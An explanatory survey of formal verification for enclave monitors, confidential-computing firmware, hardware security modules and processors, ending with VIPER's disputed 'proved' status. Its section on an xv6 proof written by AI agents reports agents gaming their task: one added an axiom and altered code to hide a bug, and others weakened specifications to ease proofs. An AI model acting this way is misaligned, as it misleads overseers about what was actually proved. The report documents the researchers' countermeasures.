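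The monitor attests to an enclave by computing a message authentication code over the enclave's measurement and a short piece of data that the enclave supplies. That data can identify a public key, which others can use to send the enclave encrypted messages. The monitor generates the secret key for these codes when the machine starts, so only enclaves on the same machine can use it to check a code. Remote attestation would need another trusted enclave to turn the code into a statement that outsiders can check, and Komodo's developers had not built one. It would also need the hardware or an early startup program to attest to the monitor, because a fake monitor could issue false attestations.

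### What Komodo assumes

Komodo needs hardware that provides memory other software can't access, a protected mode for the monitor, a root of trust for attestation, and a source of random numbers. If the attacker can tap or remove the memory chips, the hardware must also encrypt memory or keep it inside the processor package.

The prototype uses Arm's TrustZone to run Komodo and its enclaves in a secure world, separate from the ordinary operating system in the normal world. Ferraiuolo and colleagues ran it on a Raspberry Pi 2, a single-board computer that has TrustZone but can't isolate the secure world's memory. They assumed that isolation and acknowledge that this prototype offers no practical security. They expect that moving to a board with the missing features would not change the proof or the performance, because those features affect only how the machine starts up.

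The proof begins with a model of the processor that covers 25 Arm instructions, privilege modes, page tables and exceptions. The model leaves out everything the monitor doesn't use, and the verified code can't contain an instruction that the model omits. A second specification defines what each monitor call should do to the record of pages.

The developers wrote the monitor in Vale, a language for assembly code with proof annotations. Dafny, a verification tool, uses the Z3 logic solver to check that the code meets the specification. The developers verified the assembly instructions directly, so the guarantee does not depend on a compiler being correct. It still depends on the correctness of the program that prints the instructions as text for the assembler, the assembler itself, the linker and the startup program.

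### Two theorems from one comparison

The security proof again compares two runs. Let x₁ and x₂ be two states of the machine just before a monitor call, and x₁′ and x₂′ the states after it. Writing ≈ for "looks the same to the observer", the theorem is

x₁ ≈ x₂ implies x₁′ ≈ x₂′.

The confidentiality theorem assumes that a malicious operating system is working with a malicious enclave. Together they can see the ordinary registers, all unprotected memory and everything in their own enclave. They can also see what each protected page is for and how other enclaves' page tables are arranged, but not those enclaves' data or saved registers. If two states differ only in what these observers can't see, the states will still look the same to them after a monitor call. Because this holds for each call from any valid state, it also holds for any sequence of calls.

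For integrity, the observer is a trusted enclave. The two states may differ in whatever the operating system and other enclaves control, but the trusted enclave's pages must match before the call and still match after it.

The proof can't rely on what an enclave's program does, because anyone may write one. The model treats the program as an unknown function of everything the enclave can see, plus an unknown number that represents chance. This function returns the same results if both runs give it the same inputs, so the proof has to show that the monitor always gives an enclave registers and memory that depend only on that enclave's own state.

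Strict noninterference would prevent an enclave from returning an answer, so Komodo declassifies the type of exception that ended a run, the value an enclave returns on exit, and which pages it takes or gives up while running. Each declassification applies only at particular moments. For example, an enclave selects a service by putting a number in register R0, and the proof allows the monitor to use that number only after the enclave requests a service. If an interrupt arrives instead, R0 may hold a secret and must stay hidden.

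The theorems show that the monitor protects an enclave from other software, but they don't rule out mistakes in the enclave's own code. An enclave that writes its key to unprotected memory leaks it, and one that relies on a malicious message may compute a false result. An inspector's measuring program running in a Komodo enclave would therefore need its own proof.

The noninterference theorem must also be paired with the functional specification. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues point out in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019) that Komodo's theorem alone would permit a monitor call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros. The two runs the theorem compares would still look alike, because both would lose their data. Only the functional specification, which states what each call should do, rules this out.

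### What the proof cost and what it caught

Komodo has about 2,700 lines of implementation and 18,700 lines of proof. Its trusted specifications are about 4,400 lines, so a reviewer has to read more specification than there is implementation. The project took about two person-years, not counting an existing implementation of the SHA-256 hash function. Six months of this went into letting enclaves obtain memory while running, as in the delayed second version of Intel's SGX. The developers updated the security proof for this feature in three weeks.

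Before Komodo, the same group wrote an unverified version in about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly. It had serious security bugs despite its small size. The call that creates an enclave takes two page numbers, and the code checked that both pages were free but not that they were different. A malicious operating system could supply the same page twice, and the monitor would then use it for both the enclave's record and its page table. The developers noticed this bug only when they failed to prove that the call kept the monitor's record of pages consistent.

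Verification didn't prevent bugs in the trusted parts. When the developers ran the verified monitor, they found that the printing program used the wrong register in certain instructions. They had also left out barrier instructions, which make the processor finish one change before starting the next, and configured caches inconsistently, so the two worlds could read different contents from a shared page. The proof could not catch the barrier and cache errors because the processor model included neither barriers nor caches.

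The developers kept the processor model simple, even when that made the monitor's code uglier, because Dafny could check the code but people would have to trust the model. At one point in the monitor, every ordinary register holds data that belongs to the enclave, so none is free to record whether the enclave has finished. The developers put this flag in the lowest bit of the monitor's stack pointer, which avoided complicating the model.

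Entering and leaving an enclave through the software monitor took 738 clock cycles, compared with roughly 7,100 reported for SGX. The processors are very different and SGX encrypts memory, so this comparison shows only that enclaves managed in software aren't inherently slower. A test enclave that signs and orders documents ran as fast as an ordinary Linux program.

Komodo's monitor and enclaves run on a single core. Its model doesn't include a clock or cache, so the theorems don't cover timing channels. However, the SHA-256 code has a separate proof that secrets don't affect its cache use or timing. Microsoft's public code repository, *Project Komodo*, is now read-only and unmaintained.

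### Serval: letting a solver do the proof

Serval reduces the labour of proof by giving up some generality. A developer writes an interpreter for an instruction set, an ordinary program that reads each instruction and updates the registers. Serval runs this interpreter with symbols in place of numbers, which produces a formula for the result on every possible input. A solver then checks the formula against the specification, so no one has to write annotations or proof steps for the code.

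Nelson and colleagues give the example of a six-line program that computes the sign of the number in a register. If the number is negative, the program jumps to line 4, and otherwise it continues at line 2. After this conditional jump, the program counter holds the formula "4 if the number is negative, otherwise 2". An interpreter that tries to fetch the next instruction using this formula as the address wastes time on lines the program could never reach at that point. Serval splits the formula into its two cases, runs each with a definite address, and merges the results.

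Serval checks a monitor's execution from the moment the processor enters the monitor, with arbitrary values in the ordinary registers, until the monitor returns. This works only if every loop has a fixed limit, but monitor calls are usually short enough for that. Serval checks the final binary, so the compiler doesn't have to be correct, and developers can write the monitor in ordinary C.

The researchers ported Komodo and CertiKOS, a small system that isolates programs from one another, to RISC-V. Each port took about four person-weeks, with help from the existing designs and specifications. Their version of Komodo is based on the unverified C prototype and lacks attestation and the later memory features. Its automatic proofs finished in less than 15 minutes. Without the techniques for splitting and simplifying formulas, the correctness proof had not finished after two hours.

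Serval could not express Komodo's original security theorem, which covers enclave runs of any length. The researchers using Serval instead proved another form of noninterference, built from conditions on single steps. They found the two hard to compare, and each may rule out bugs that the other allows.

The choice of definition made a difference for CertiKOS. In the original system, each program may start up to N others, and a new program gets the identification number

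N × (parent's number) + (number of children so far) + 1.

If N is 10 and program 2 starts a program numbered 24, the new program can work out that its parent already had three children. The original security proof succeeded despite this leak because its definition of security didn't restrict what a parent reveals when it creates a child. The proof failed under the definition used with Serval, which does restrict this. In the new version, the parent chooses the child's number.

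Serval also found 18 new bugs in existing software, and the developers confirmed and fixed all of them. Fifteen were in the Linux kernel code that translates small programs, called BPF programs, into machine instructions. Linux's large set of tests for this code had missed them. The other three were in Keystone, an open-source enclave monitor for RISC-V. Among other problems, Keystone let an enclave create further enclaves inside itself, which broke the rule that one enclave must not influence another's state.

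### Arm's realms

Komodo and Serval's monitors avoid the hardest problem in commercial machines, where several cores may run the monitor at once, but the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has to handle it. CCA protects entire virtual machines, called realms, from the hypervisor, the program that normally controls them. A cloud customer can then run an ordinary operating system and its applications in a realm without trusting the cloud provider's software.

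CCA adds a realm world and a root world to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The root world controls switching between the others. A hardware table lists which world owns each 4-kilobyte block of memory, and the processor checks it on every access. A trusted program called the realm management monitor creates realms and isolates them from each other. A second trusted program, the more privileged root monitor, changes the hardware table.

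To give a realm more memory, the hypervisor requests that the realm monitor take over a block. The realm monitor checks its records and requests that the root monitor move the block. The root monitor confirms that the block belongs to the normal world before it changes the table. From then on, the hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading the block. The hypervisor can still take memory back or stop running the realm, because CCA protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

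Li, Li and colleagues (2022), from Columbia University and Arm, verified an early prototype of both monitors in Coq in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*. To let several cores change page tables at the same time, the monitor locks one level of a table, then the next, and only then releases the first. An Arm core may also see another core's writes out of order. The researchers identified conditions under which this reordering makes no difference and proved that the code meets them, so they could do the rest of the proof on a simpler machine where every core sees writes in the same order.

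Ordinary noninterference doesn't suit CCA, because the hypervisor can affect a realm by taking away its memory without its permission. Li and colleagues instead described an ideal machine in which each realm has physically separate memory and registers, and information passes to and from untrusted software only through explicit channels. They proved, through 43 layers of increasingly abstract specifications, that the real monitors behave like this machine. The ideal machine's specification is about 200 lines, and a reader can learn from it what the proof guarantees without reading the much longer specification of the real system. The guarantee holds only if the silicon matches the proof's model of an Arm processor.

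CCA hardware did not exist yet, so the researchers ran the prototype on Arm's simulator. They moved it to an existing Arm processor to estimate its speed and found a modest slowdown for real applications. The proof does not cover timing channels, deliberately induced hardware errors, or attackers who probe the memory chips.

Arm has also done its own verification. According to slides by Arm's Vafeiadi Bila (2024), *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI*, engineers translated the monitor's published specification by hand into HOL4, a proof assistant, which helped them find unclear passages. They then proved an invariant about ownership. It ensures, for example, that a realm's data block appears only once in that realm's protected addresses and that no other realm can reach it. The invariant rules out an important class of mistakes, but it is weaker than the theorem about the ideal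 machine because it describes only single runs. Arm also used CBMC, a model checker for C programs, to check that a reference implementation follows the specification.

The specification kept changing during this work. Vafeiadi Bila notes that the published version was 1.0, while many chip makers were targeting version 1.1, still an early draft. Planned features included 19 new commands for attaching devices to realms and nine for dividing a realm into isolated parts. Each new command needs its own proof that it preserves the invariant.

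Manufacturers can start from TF-RMM, a maintained implementation of Arm's specification, instead of the academic prototype. Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026) documents TF-RMM, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* explains how Linux runs inside a realm. The Coq proofs, which VeriGu's *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* makes publicly available, concern the prototype. A buyer of a CCA machine can't assume that the proofs apply to its firmware, even if that firmware offers the same commands.

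VeriSMo (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a verified security module for AMD's confidential virtual machines. It runs inside the virtual machine and provides services that customers can no longer entrust to the hypervisor. The module is written in Rust, and its proofs cover correctness, information flow, and the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity. The main difficulty was that a hostile hypervisor can interrupt the module and change the state of the hardware at any time.

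### When the processor differs from the model

Every monitor proof assumes that the processor behaves as modeled. In Komodo's model, for example, the processor has no stored address translations left after the monitor clears them. If a real processor kept one, an enclave might still reach a page that the monitor had given to another enclave, even though the proof was correct.

Nelson and colleagues found two mismatches of this kind in the U54, the commercial RISC-V core on which they ran their monitors. The first made memory protection stricter than it should be when a program used very large pages, which was inconvenient but didn't leak information. The second was more serious because it could let one program learn about another's activity. The U54 ignored the setting that should let the monitor stop other programs from reading the processor's performance counters, which count events such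 as instructions executed. The researchers discovered this only because they tested the processor separately, and they changed their monitors to save and restore the counters whenever the processor switches programs.

Timing is a larger gap in the guarantee, because a processor can match the monitor's model exactly and still leak secrets through its cache. Komodo's theorem would hold even then, because it covers only what an observer can learn from registers and memory.

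Proofs about the hardware can close this gap in two ways. A processor proved with Granite would protect an enclave only if the enclave's program followed the constant-time rules. Strong timing isolation places the requirements on the hardware instead. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (2024), Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues proved in Coq that a pipelined, multicore RISC-V design keeps its enclaves as separate in timing as if they ran on separate machines with no connection to one another. They didn't have to prove that the processor executes instructions correctly.

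| System | What the proof establishes | Hardware assumed | Timing covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Monitor is correct; enclaves keep confidentiality and integrity | One Arm core with TrustZone and isolated memory | No |
| Komodo on RISC-V (Nelson and colleagues) | Monitor is correct; a different form of noninterference | One RISC-V core with memory protection | No |
| CCA prototype (Li and colleagues) | Monitors are correct and behave like an ideal machine with separate realms | Multicore Arm processor with CCA | No |
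| CCA specification (Vafeiadi Bila) | Ownership rules hold; reference C code follows the specification | Arm processor with CCA | No |
| Strong timing isolation | Enclaves can't affect one another's timing | None below the RTL, which is what the proof covers | Yes, by clock cycle |
| Granite (Lau and colleagues) | Processor is correct; only facts in the contract affect timing | Memory whose response time doesn't depend on stored data | Yes, by clock cycle |

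The monitor proofs and the timing proofs can't be combined directly. Komodo's model doesn't include clock cycles and describes an Arm processor rather than a RISC-V one. A combined proof would need a single description of the processor that the monitor proof assumes and the hardware proof shows the hardware satisfies.

Some Intel processors can reserve part of the cache for one program. Doing this whenever an enclave started would block many cache attacks, but SGX had no way to switch it on. A software monitor could do so with a few extra instructions, and Komodo's developers expected a later version to include this. They would then have to add the cache to their model and prove that the monitor partitions it correctly every time it enters an enclave.

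## How much of a device can one proof cover, and at what cost?

An enclave monitor and the processor it runs on can each have a correct proof, yet the combination can still fail if the two proofs describe the processor differently.

An error in xv6, a small teaching operating system, shows how this can happen. Page tables contain bits that record whether software has used or changed a page. A RISC-V processor can update these bits itself or interrupt the operating system to do it. Under the official specification, a processor starts in the mode that interrupts. xv6 needed the processor to update the bits but never selected that mode. Its developers hadn't noticed because they had tested it only on QEMU, an emulator that starts in the mode xv6 needed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, discovered the error when they tried to prove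 xv6 correct on the official model. With a model based on QEMU, the proof could have succeeded, and xv6 would still have failed on a processor proved to follow the specification.

### One description for both proofs

A combined theorem avoids this problem by using the same model of the instruction set, M, in both the software and hardware proofs. The software proof shows that the program meets its specification when it runs on M, and the hardware proof shows that the circuit does only what M allows. Together they show that the circuit running the program meets the specification. As with Granite's leakage contract, nobody has to trust M, because the final theorem doesn't mention it.

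In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) used Coq to prove a single theorem covering an application, its device drivers, the compiler and a pipelined RISC-V processor. Earlier projects had made the task easier by inventing new instruction sets, using unrealistic input and output, or limiting how the application could interact with the outside world. The demonstration system controls an internet-connected light bulb. The researchers had two Coq descriptions of RISC-V, one suited to hardware proofs and one to software proofs, so they also had to prove that the two match.

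Their theorem establishes functional correctness only, so it doesn't rule out timing leaks.

*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) describes VRASED, an earlier design that combines its proofs differently. VRASED divides attestation between a program and a small hardware module. A model checker verifies the module's Verilog against rules that must hold throughout execution. Separate proofs cover the program's memory safety, correctness and cryptographic security, and a final proof shows that these properties and the hardware rules together make the attestation secure.

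As interrupts in Granite showed, a circuit can stay within what M allows and still leak. Keeping secrets also requires that no step from the specification down to the circuit adds a new leak.

### Revealing no more than the specification

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small device that keeps a secret and performs a few operations with it. Certificate authorities, for example, use HSMs to sign certificates. An HSM must stay secure even if an attacker controls the computer it is plugged into. A guarantee processor would similarly hold secrets, accept few commands and sit inside a data centre that the other side controls. Researchers at MIT developed proofs for devices of this kind in three projects.

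The first, Notary, is a prototype USB stick with a display and buttons, on which a user approves actions such as Bitcoin payments. Several approval programs share the stick, and a malicious one might try to read what another has left behind. *Want Strong Isolation?* (DEF CON, 2019) describes how Notary runs the kernel and the programs on separate processors and completely resets the programs' processor between tasks. A processor's reset signal doesn't necessarily clear everything, so Notary's developers proved that the circuit and its start-up code always reach the same state, whatever the previous program left in the processor. The proof supports the separation between programs but doesn't show that any of them is correct.

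The second project, Knox, covers everything the device does. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) compares the real device with an imaginary one. An attacker sets the real device's input wires and reads its output wires in every clock cycle. In the imaginary device, the wires connect to an emulator, a program that doesn't have the secrets and can only issue the commands in the specification and receive the answers.

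The real device passes if there is an emulator whose wire signals always match the device's. An attacker can then learn nothing from the wires that they couldn't also learn by sending permitted commands. The definition also includes a driver, which describes how an honest computer sends commands and reads replies. The definition requires those replies to be correct, so it covers correctness as well as secrecy.

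No emulator can reproduce the leaky PIN comparator's timing. When the attacker guesses 7000, the emulator passes the guess to the specification, which returns "no" whether the PIN is 7391 or 2391. The emulator therefore has no basis for choosing whether to raise "done" after two cycles or after one.

Noninterference with declassification doesn't fit these devices well, because it needs separate secret and public inputs, and an HSM receives both over the same wires. One of the Knox devices combines each password with a stored secret and returns a hash. A rule that treated passwords as public input would let the device reveal old passwords later. Knox's definition forbids that, because the specification has no command that returns old passwords.

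The emulator must also run in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, it could get a public key from the specification and calculate the private key from it, so a device that leaks the private key could still be proved secure. Declassifying an encrypted secret created a similar loophole. In Knox, people close it by inspecting the emulator's code, which the researchers say is simple enough to inspect easily.

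### The PIN counter that an attacker could reset

The Knox team verified three devices: the password hasher, a token that produces one-time login codes, and a backup device that returns a stored secret to anyone who enters the right PIN. Each has about 3,000 lines of hardware and software code. The core of each specification is 5 to 32 lines long, and each proof is 470 to 830 lines. Checking took from about 50 minutes to 3.6 hours on a 2014 processor. Proving that the backup device also survives a loss of power at any moment raised the longest check to 16 hours.

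The backup device stops responding after ten wrong PIN guesses. An early version compared PINs in constant time and handled power failures correctly, but an attacker could get around the limit. The software added one to a stored counter after a wrong guess and set the counter to zero after a right one. The compiler had turned this choice into a branch that took slightly longer when the guess was wrong. An attacker could therefore make a guess and cut the power after a right guess would have cleared the counter but before a wrong guess would have increased it. Wrong guesses would then go uncounted, and an attacker who tried every PIN this way would eventually enter the right one and reset the counter.

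This code would have passed a functional test and a check for constant-time comparison. The Knox proof failed because no emulator limited to the specification's commands could make unrecorded guesses. The researchers rewrote the code so that the counter changes at the same moment in both cases.

Knox treats the processor and its software as a single circuit and runs it symbolically from start to finish. It only has to prove that the processor runs this one program correctly, not every program. But this approach can't handle public-key signatures, because the mathematical definition of a signature differs too much from optimized code running on a pipelined processor for a solver to connect the two in one step.

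The definition also requires a deterministic specification, which excludes devices that use a physical source of randomness. Knox devices can use a pseudorandom generator instead, and Zhao (2024) extended the definition to true random number generators.

### Five levels from a specification to wires

In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues present Parfait, which divides the gap between specification and circuit that Knox could not bridge into smaller steps. They prove that Knox's definition is transitive. If the C code reveals no more than the specification, and the circuit reveals no more than the C code, then the circuit reveals no more than the specification. They can therefore use a different method for each step.

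| Level | One step of the model | Link to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Specification in F*, a proof-oriented language | One command | Proof by the application's developer |
| Implementation in Low*, a C-like part of F* | One command, encoded as bytes | KaRaMeL compiler |
| C program | One command, encoded as bytes | CompCert, a verified compiler |
| Assembly program | One command, encoded as bytes | Solver-based proof with Knox2 |
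| Complete circuit with its software | One clock cycle | |

The main example is a device that signs certificates, and its specification is about 40 lines long. "Initialize" stores two keys, which no command returns. One is the signing key, and the device uses the other with a counter to generate a number for each signature. This number must never repeat, because in this signature scheme a repeat can expose the signing key. "Sign" returns a signature and increases the counter, or returns nothing once the counter has reached its maximum.

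The proof of the first link requires the implementation to match the specification even when errors occur. Signing can fail for several reasons, some of which depend on secret values, but the specification returns the same empty reply in every case. An implementation that returned different error codes would fail the proof. One that stopped early on an error would pass at this level, because each command counts as a single step, but it would fail at the circuit level. The researchers' code always computes a signature and erases it at the end if any check has failed.

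Parfait's proof deals with timing only at its last level. There the emulator runs a second copy of the circuit, with dummy data in place of the secrets, much like Granite's shadow core. When the copy finishes processing a command, the emulator gets the answer from the specification and inserts it into the copy. If a secret affects the timing, the real circuit and the copy go out of sync and the proof fails, whether the cause is the programmer's code, the compiler or a multiplier whose speed depends on its operands. Parfait therefore needs no leakage contract, but its result applies only to the program in the device's memory.

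Computing a signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles. By the end, the formulas for the assembly program's result and the circuit's result are too complicated for a solver to compare. Knox2 therefore pauses the program and the circuit at matching instructions. If the solver can show that a register holds the same value in both, Knox2 replaces the register's two formulas with one new symbol and continues. This splits the comparison into hundreds of millions of small solver queries.

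The links between levels are weaker in Parfait than in Erbsen and colleagues' system. Parfait's proofs use several tools, and the researchers connect the proofs with an argument on paper. For example, they assume that KaRaMeL and CompCert give the same meaning to the C program that KaRaMeL produces and CompCert compiles. The proof of KaRaMeL is only partial and is also on paper. The trusted computing base includes both compilers and the proof tools. It doesn't include GCC, the ordinary compiler that builds the final software image, because Knox2 checks that image.

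### What the signing devices cost

Athalye and colleagues verified two applications, the certificate signer and a password hasher, each on two small open-source processors, Ibex and PicoRV32. The signer on Ibex has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware code. A reviewer of the device has to read the 40-line specification and about 100 lines of driver code.

The proof took about 500 lines for the signer's software and 310 for the hardware, and checking the hardware took 80 hours of computation. Once the signer was finished, a developer wrote and verified the password hasher in two hours. Moving the applications to PicoRV32 took another two hours and changed ten lines of proof.

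These figures don't include the effort of building the first device. The researchers built the signer and the Parfait tools together, so they couldn't separate the effort spent on each. They also reused code and proofs from the HACL* library. The two-hour figures show how little effort an organisation with these tools and experts would need to add a similar device.

The signer produces 1.1 signatures per second. Two commercial HSMs produce 12.5 and 13.7, although they use different processors and clock rates. Most of the difference comes from CompCert, which produces slower code than GCC. With GCC, the same device reaches 8.1 signatures per second, but the proof no longer covers it. The verified version would be too slow for a busy certificate authority but fast enough for a device that signs one report a minute.

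The team also had to simplify Ibex by removing its asynchronous resets, which the tools don't support, and replacing its multiplier. They expect faster processors that execute instructions out of order to need new techniques.

### Proofs about cores near to use

Parfait proves one program at a time, so a device that will run many programs needs a proof of the processor itself. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's open-source version of Ibex for small embedded devices, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*. lowRISC, which maintains Ibex, chose the CHERIoT-Ibex RTL for its Sonata development board.

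CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and a list of permitted operations. A hidden tag bit shows whether the capability is valid. Programs can make new capabilities from old ones only by narrowing the bounds or removing permissions, a rule called monotonicity. If the processor breaks this rule, a program can give itself access to another program's memory.

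Designers can also easily make mistakes in handling the bounds. To save space, the processor stores each bound as a 9-bit number and a shared exponent, and takes the missing leading bits from the address. Suppose the exponent is 1 and the stored numbers are 0 and 500. For an address below 1,000, the bounds decode to 0 and 1,000. If a program moves the address to 1,024, the same stored bits decode to 1,024 and 2,024, a different region. The processor has to detect such cases and mark the capability as invalid.

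RISC-V's official model and Microsoft's CHERIoT specification are both written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Earlier teams had to translate such specifications by hand for hardware tools, but Ploix and colleagues built a prototype compiler that does this automatically. They proved that the processor and the Sail specification, started from the same state, produce the same stream of memory reads and writes, however long they run. They also proved that the processor doesn't get stuck, provided that memory responds and awaited interrupts arrive within a fixed time.

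The work exposed about 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity. The result covers the content and order of memory accesses, so it doesn't rule out timing leaks. It does show that the processor executes instructions correctly, which Tan and colleagues' method and similar methods assume.

A proof about software could use the same specification, but nobody has yet finished one for a complete CHERIoT device. Vijayaraghavan's slides (2025), *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, describe a plan to verify the processor, loader, updater and operating system, with the processor written in Guru, a hardware language inside Rocq.

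Kôika, another hardware language inside Rocq, has already supported a narrower proof about a small RISC-V processor with a shadow stack, which keeps a protected second copy of each function's return address. The proof shows that the processor always halts if a function tries to return to a different address, a common sign of an attack, and otherwise behaves as it would without the shadow stack. A 2025 extension added privilege levels, exceptions and memory protection, which an enclave monitor needs, in about 1,500 lines of Rocq.

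### State explosion and human effort

All these projects face state explosion. A circuit with n bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, so sixteen 32-bit registers alone can hold 2⁵¹² combinations of values. Comparing two copies of the circuit squares the number of states. Symbolic tools avoid listing the states, but their formulas can also grow too large to solve.

The remedy is to divide the problem. Ploix and colleagues verify one type of instruction at a time, Parfait verifies one level at a time, and Granite, by Lau and colleagues, uses separate modules.

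Dividing the problem leaves less work for the computer but more for people, who have to state exactly what holds where the parts meet. For CHERIoT-Ibex, the main method was k-induction, which assumes that a property has held for k consecutive cycles and tries to prove it for the next. As with UPEC, a failed attempt often starts from a state that the processor could never reach, and an engineer has to add an invariant that excludes that state. The team found almost all its invariants by hand in this way.

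Where researchers report their working time, it varies enormously.

| Work | Code verified | Proof written | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | 2,700 lines | 18,700 lines | About two person-years |
| Komodo moved to RISC-V with Serval | A simpler monitor in C | No proof steps for the code | About four person-weeks |
| Parfait, second application | 1,000 lines of software | 200 lines | Two hours |
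| Parfait, second processor | 3,000 lines of hardware | 10 changed lines | Two hours |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |

The effort figures for Komodo and xv6 include starting from scratch, while the other three projects built on finished work. Proof length is also a poor measure of effort, because Serval and Parfait use a solver for much of the proof.

### Proofs written by AI agents

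The xv6 proof is a large test of whether AI systems can take over the labour of writing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in parallel to write most of the proof. xv6 runs on several cores and has a file system, and its authors didn't design it for verification. The main theorem specifies what may appear on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers the compiled kernel and several programs, and accounts for power failure at any moment.

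The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, to verify about two and a half times as much code as Komodo. This suggests a large saving, but the xv6 proof doesn't include noninterference, as Komodo's does, so it leaves open whether one program can learn another's data. The xv6 proof also extends only down to the Sail model of the processor. The researchers tested that model against an emulator, a commercial board and a simulated open-source core, but did not prove that any RTL matches it.

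Agents also made it practical to keep a proof up to date. The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small change to the source code can break it in many places. An agent could repair the proof within several hours. The researchers doubt that human experts would want to do this after every change.

Rocq checked the 1.6 million lines, so nobody had to read them. The researchers have since moved the whole development to Lean. During the move, an agent found an error in the tool that translates the official RISC-V model into Lean.

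The researchers still planned the framework, designed many of the intermediate specifications, and wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper. Agents were good at proving a clearly stated result but poor at finding useful abstractions. When the agents first worked on the file system, they described everything in terms of bytes on the disk, and the proofs became unmanageable until the researchers made them use concepts such as files and directories. Several times, an agent kept adding definitions for days without getting closer to a proof. Each time, the researchers concluded that they themselves had not understood the problem well enough, and they started again with a more precise goal.

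Agents sometimes changed what they were asked to prove. One agent, trying to verify a function without noticing that it contained a bug, altered xv6 and added an axiom (a statement that Rocq accepts without proof), which hid the problem. Others weakened a function's specification to make it easier to prove. The researchers responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents would know which files not to change, and by automatically listing every axiom the main theorem depends on.

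Neither measure would catch a theorem that is true but too weak. Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished, and it reported that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty. The theorem assumed that after every restart the disk held a fresh copy of its original contents, rather than whatever it held when the power failed. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid under that assumption. An agent had recorded the flaw in a design document, but in a long list of minor details that the researchers had not read in full.

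## What can still be wrong when the proof is correct?

As the empty theorem about xv6 showed, a proof assistant can't check that a theorem is the one people needed.

A processor with a valid proof can still fail to protect its users for four reasons, even before anyone manufactures the chip or attacks it physically. The specification may permit a leak, as the usual constant-time contract did until Granite's developers found that it omitted two control registers. The proof may assume something that isn't true in use. The proof may also leave out part of the design. Finally, a tool may be faulty, such as the proof checker or a program that translates the design from one language into another.

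### VIPER, a processor sold as proved

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, developed VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. It was intended for uses where a design error could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Its designers kept it simple enough to analyse. It had no interrupts, and it stopped on an illegal instruction or an unexpected arithmetic overflow.

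*The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes promotional material that described VIPER as having a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who wrote the paper and had done much of the proof work, considered such claims misleading. NASA commissioned a separate review from two verification specialists in Texas. Their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) examined each link between VIPER's four levels of description.

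| Levels compared | Evidence that they match |
|---|---|
| Top level (effect of each instruction) and major-state machine (phases of each instruction) | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Major-state machine and block model (arithmetic unit, decoder and other units) | No machine-checked proof attempted |
| Top level and block model | Unfinished machine-checked proof |
| Block model and gates | Simulation, with no proof that it covered every case |

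Cohn completed the first proof in the proof assistant HOL. It took six months and more than a million inference steps. An RSRE scientist had already proved the same link by hand, but Cohn found errors in the major-state description that invalidated his proof. For example, the processor in the description checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one just fetched. The designers had written the major-state description for the proof and hadn't built the circuit from it, so the chips didn't have this error, but the corrected proof also showed little about them. The proof didn't cover VIPER's arithmetic either, because both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit and Cohn never had to work out what it computed.

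The block model was partly a diagram, which Cohn had to turn into logic. In her first version she swapped the names of two wires. The results still looked plausible, and she noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection. She then derived what the block model does for each instruction but didn't prove that this matches the top level. For addition, both levels keep the lowest 32 bits of a sum, but the sum has 34 bits at the top level and 33 in the block model. The two results are fairly obviously equal, but other cases were much less clear.

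Below the block model, RSRE simulated the gates with some inputs marked as unknown, so one simulation covered many cases. This found errors in the early designs that RSRE thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. The method amounts to a proof if the simulations cover every input, but nobody proved that RSRE's 6,000 or so patterns did. The team also tested the arithmetic unit only in four-bit slices. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, wrote that his team repeated this work in 1989 with a better tool and confirmed all of a later version except its comparators.

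The top-level specification had gaps too. It didn't cover resets or what happens when memory fails to respond, although stopping when memory doesn't respond was one of VIPER's safety features. It defined addition on strings of bits without relating them to signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds two integers correctly. Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although they praised the attempt.

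### What Cohn thought a proof could establish

Cohn argued that nobody can prove anything about a designer's intention or a physical chip, because neither is a mathematical object. A proof connects two written models, so it can't show whether the more abstract model captures the intention or whether the more concrete one describes the chip.

Cohn wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to state which levels the proof connects, what behaviour it leaves out and what conditions it assumes. VIPER's manufacturers and verifiers had apparently worked from different design documents, so an error in one set might never appear in the other. She guessed that such abstract proofs still contributed relatively little to the safety of real systems, and thought this was a reason for more research.

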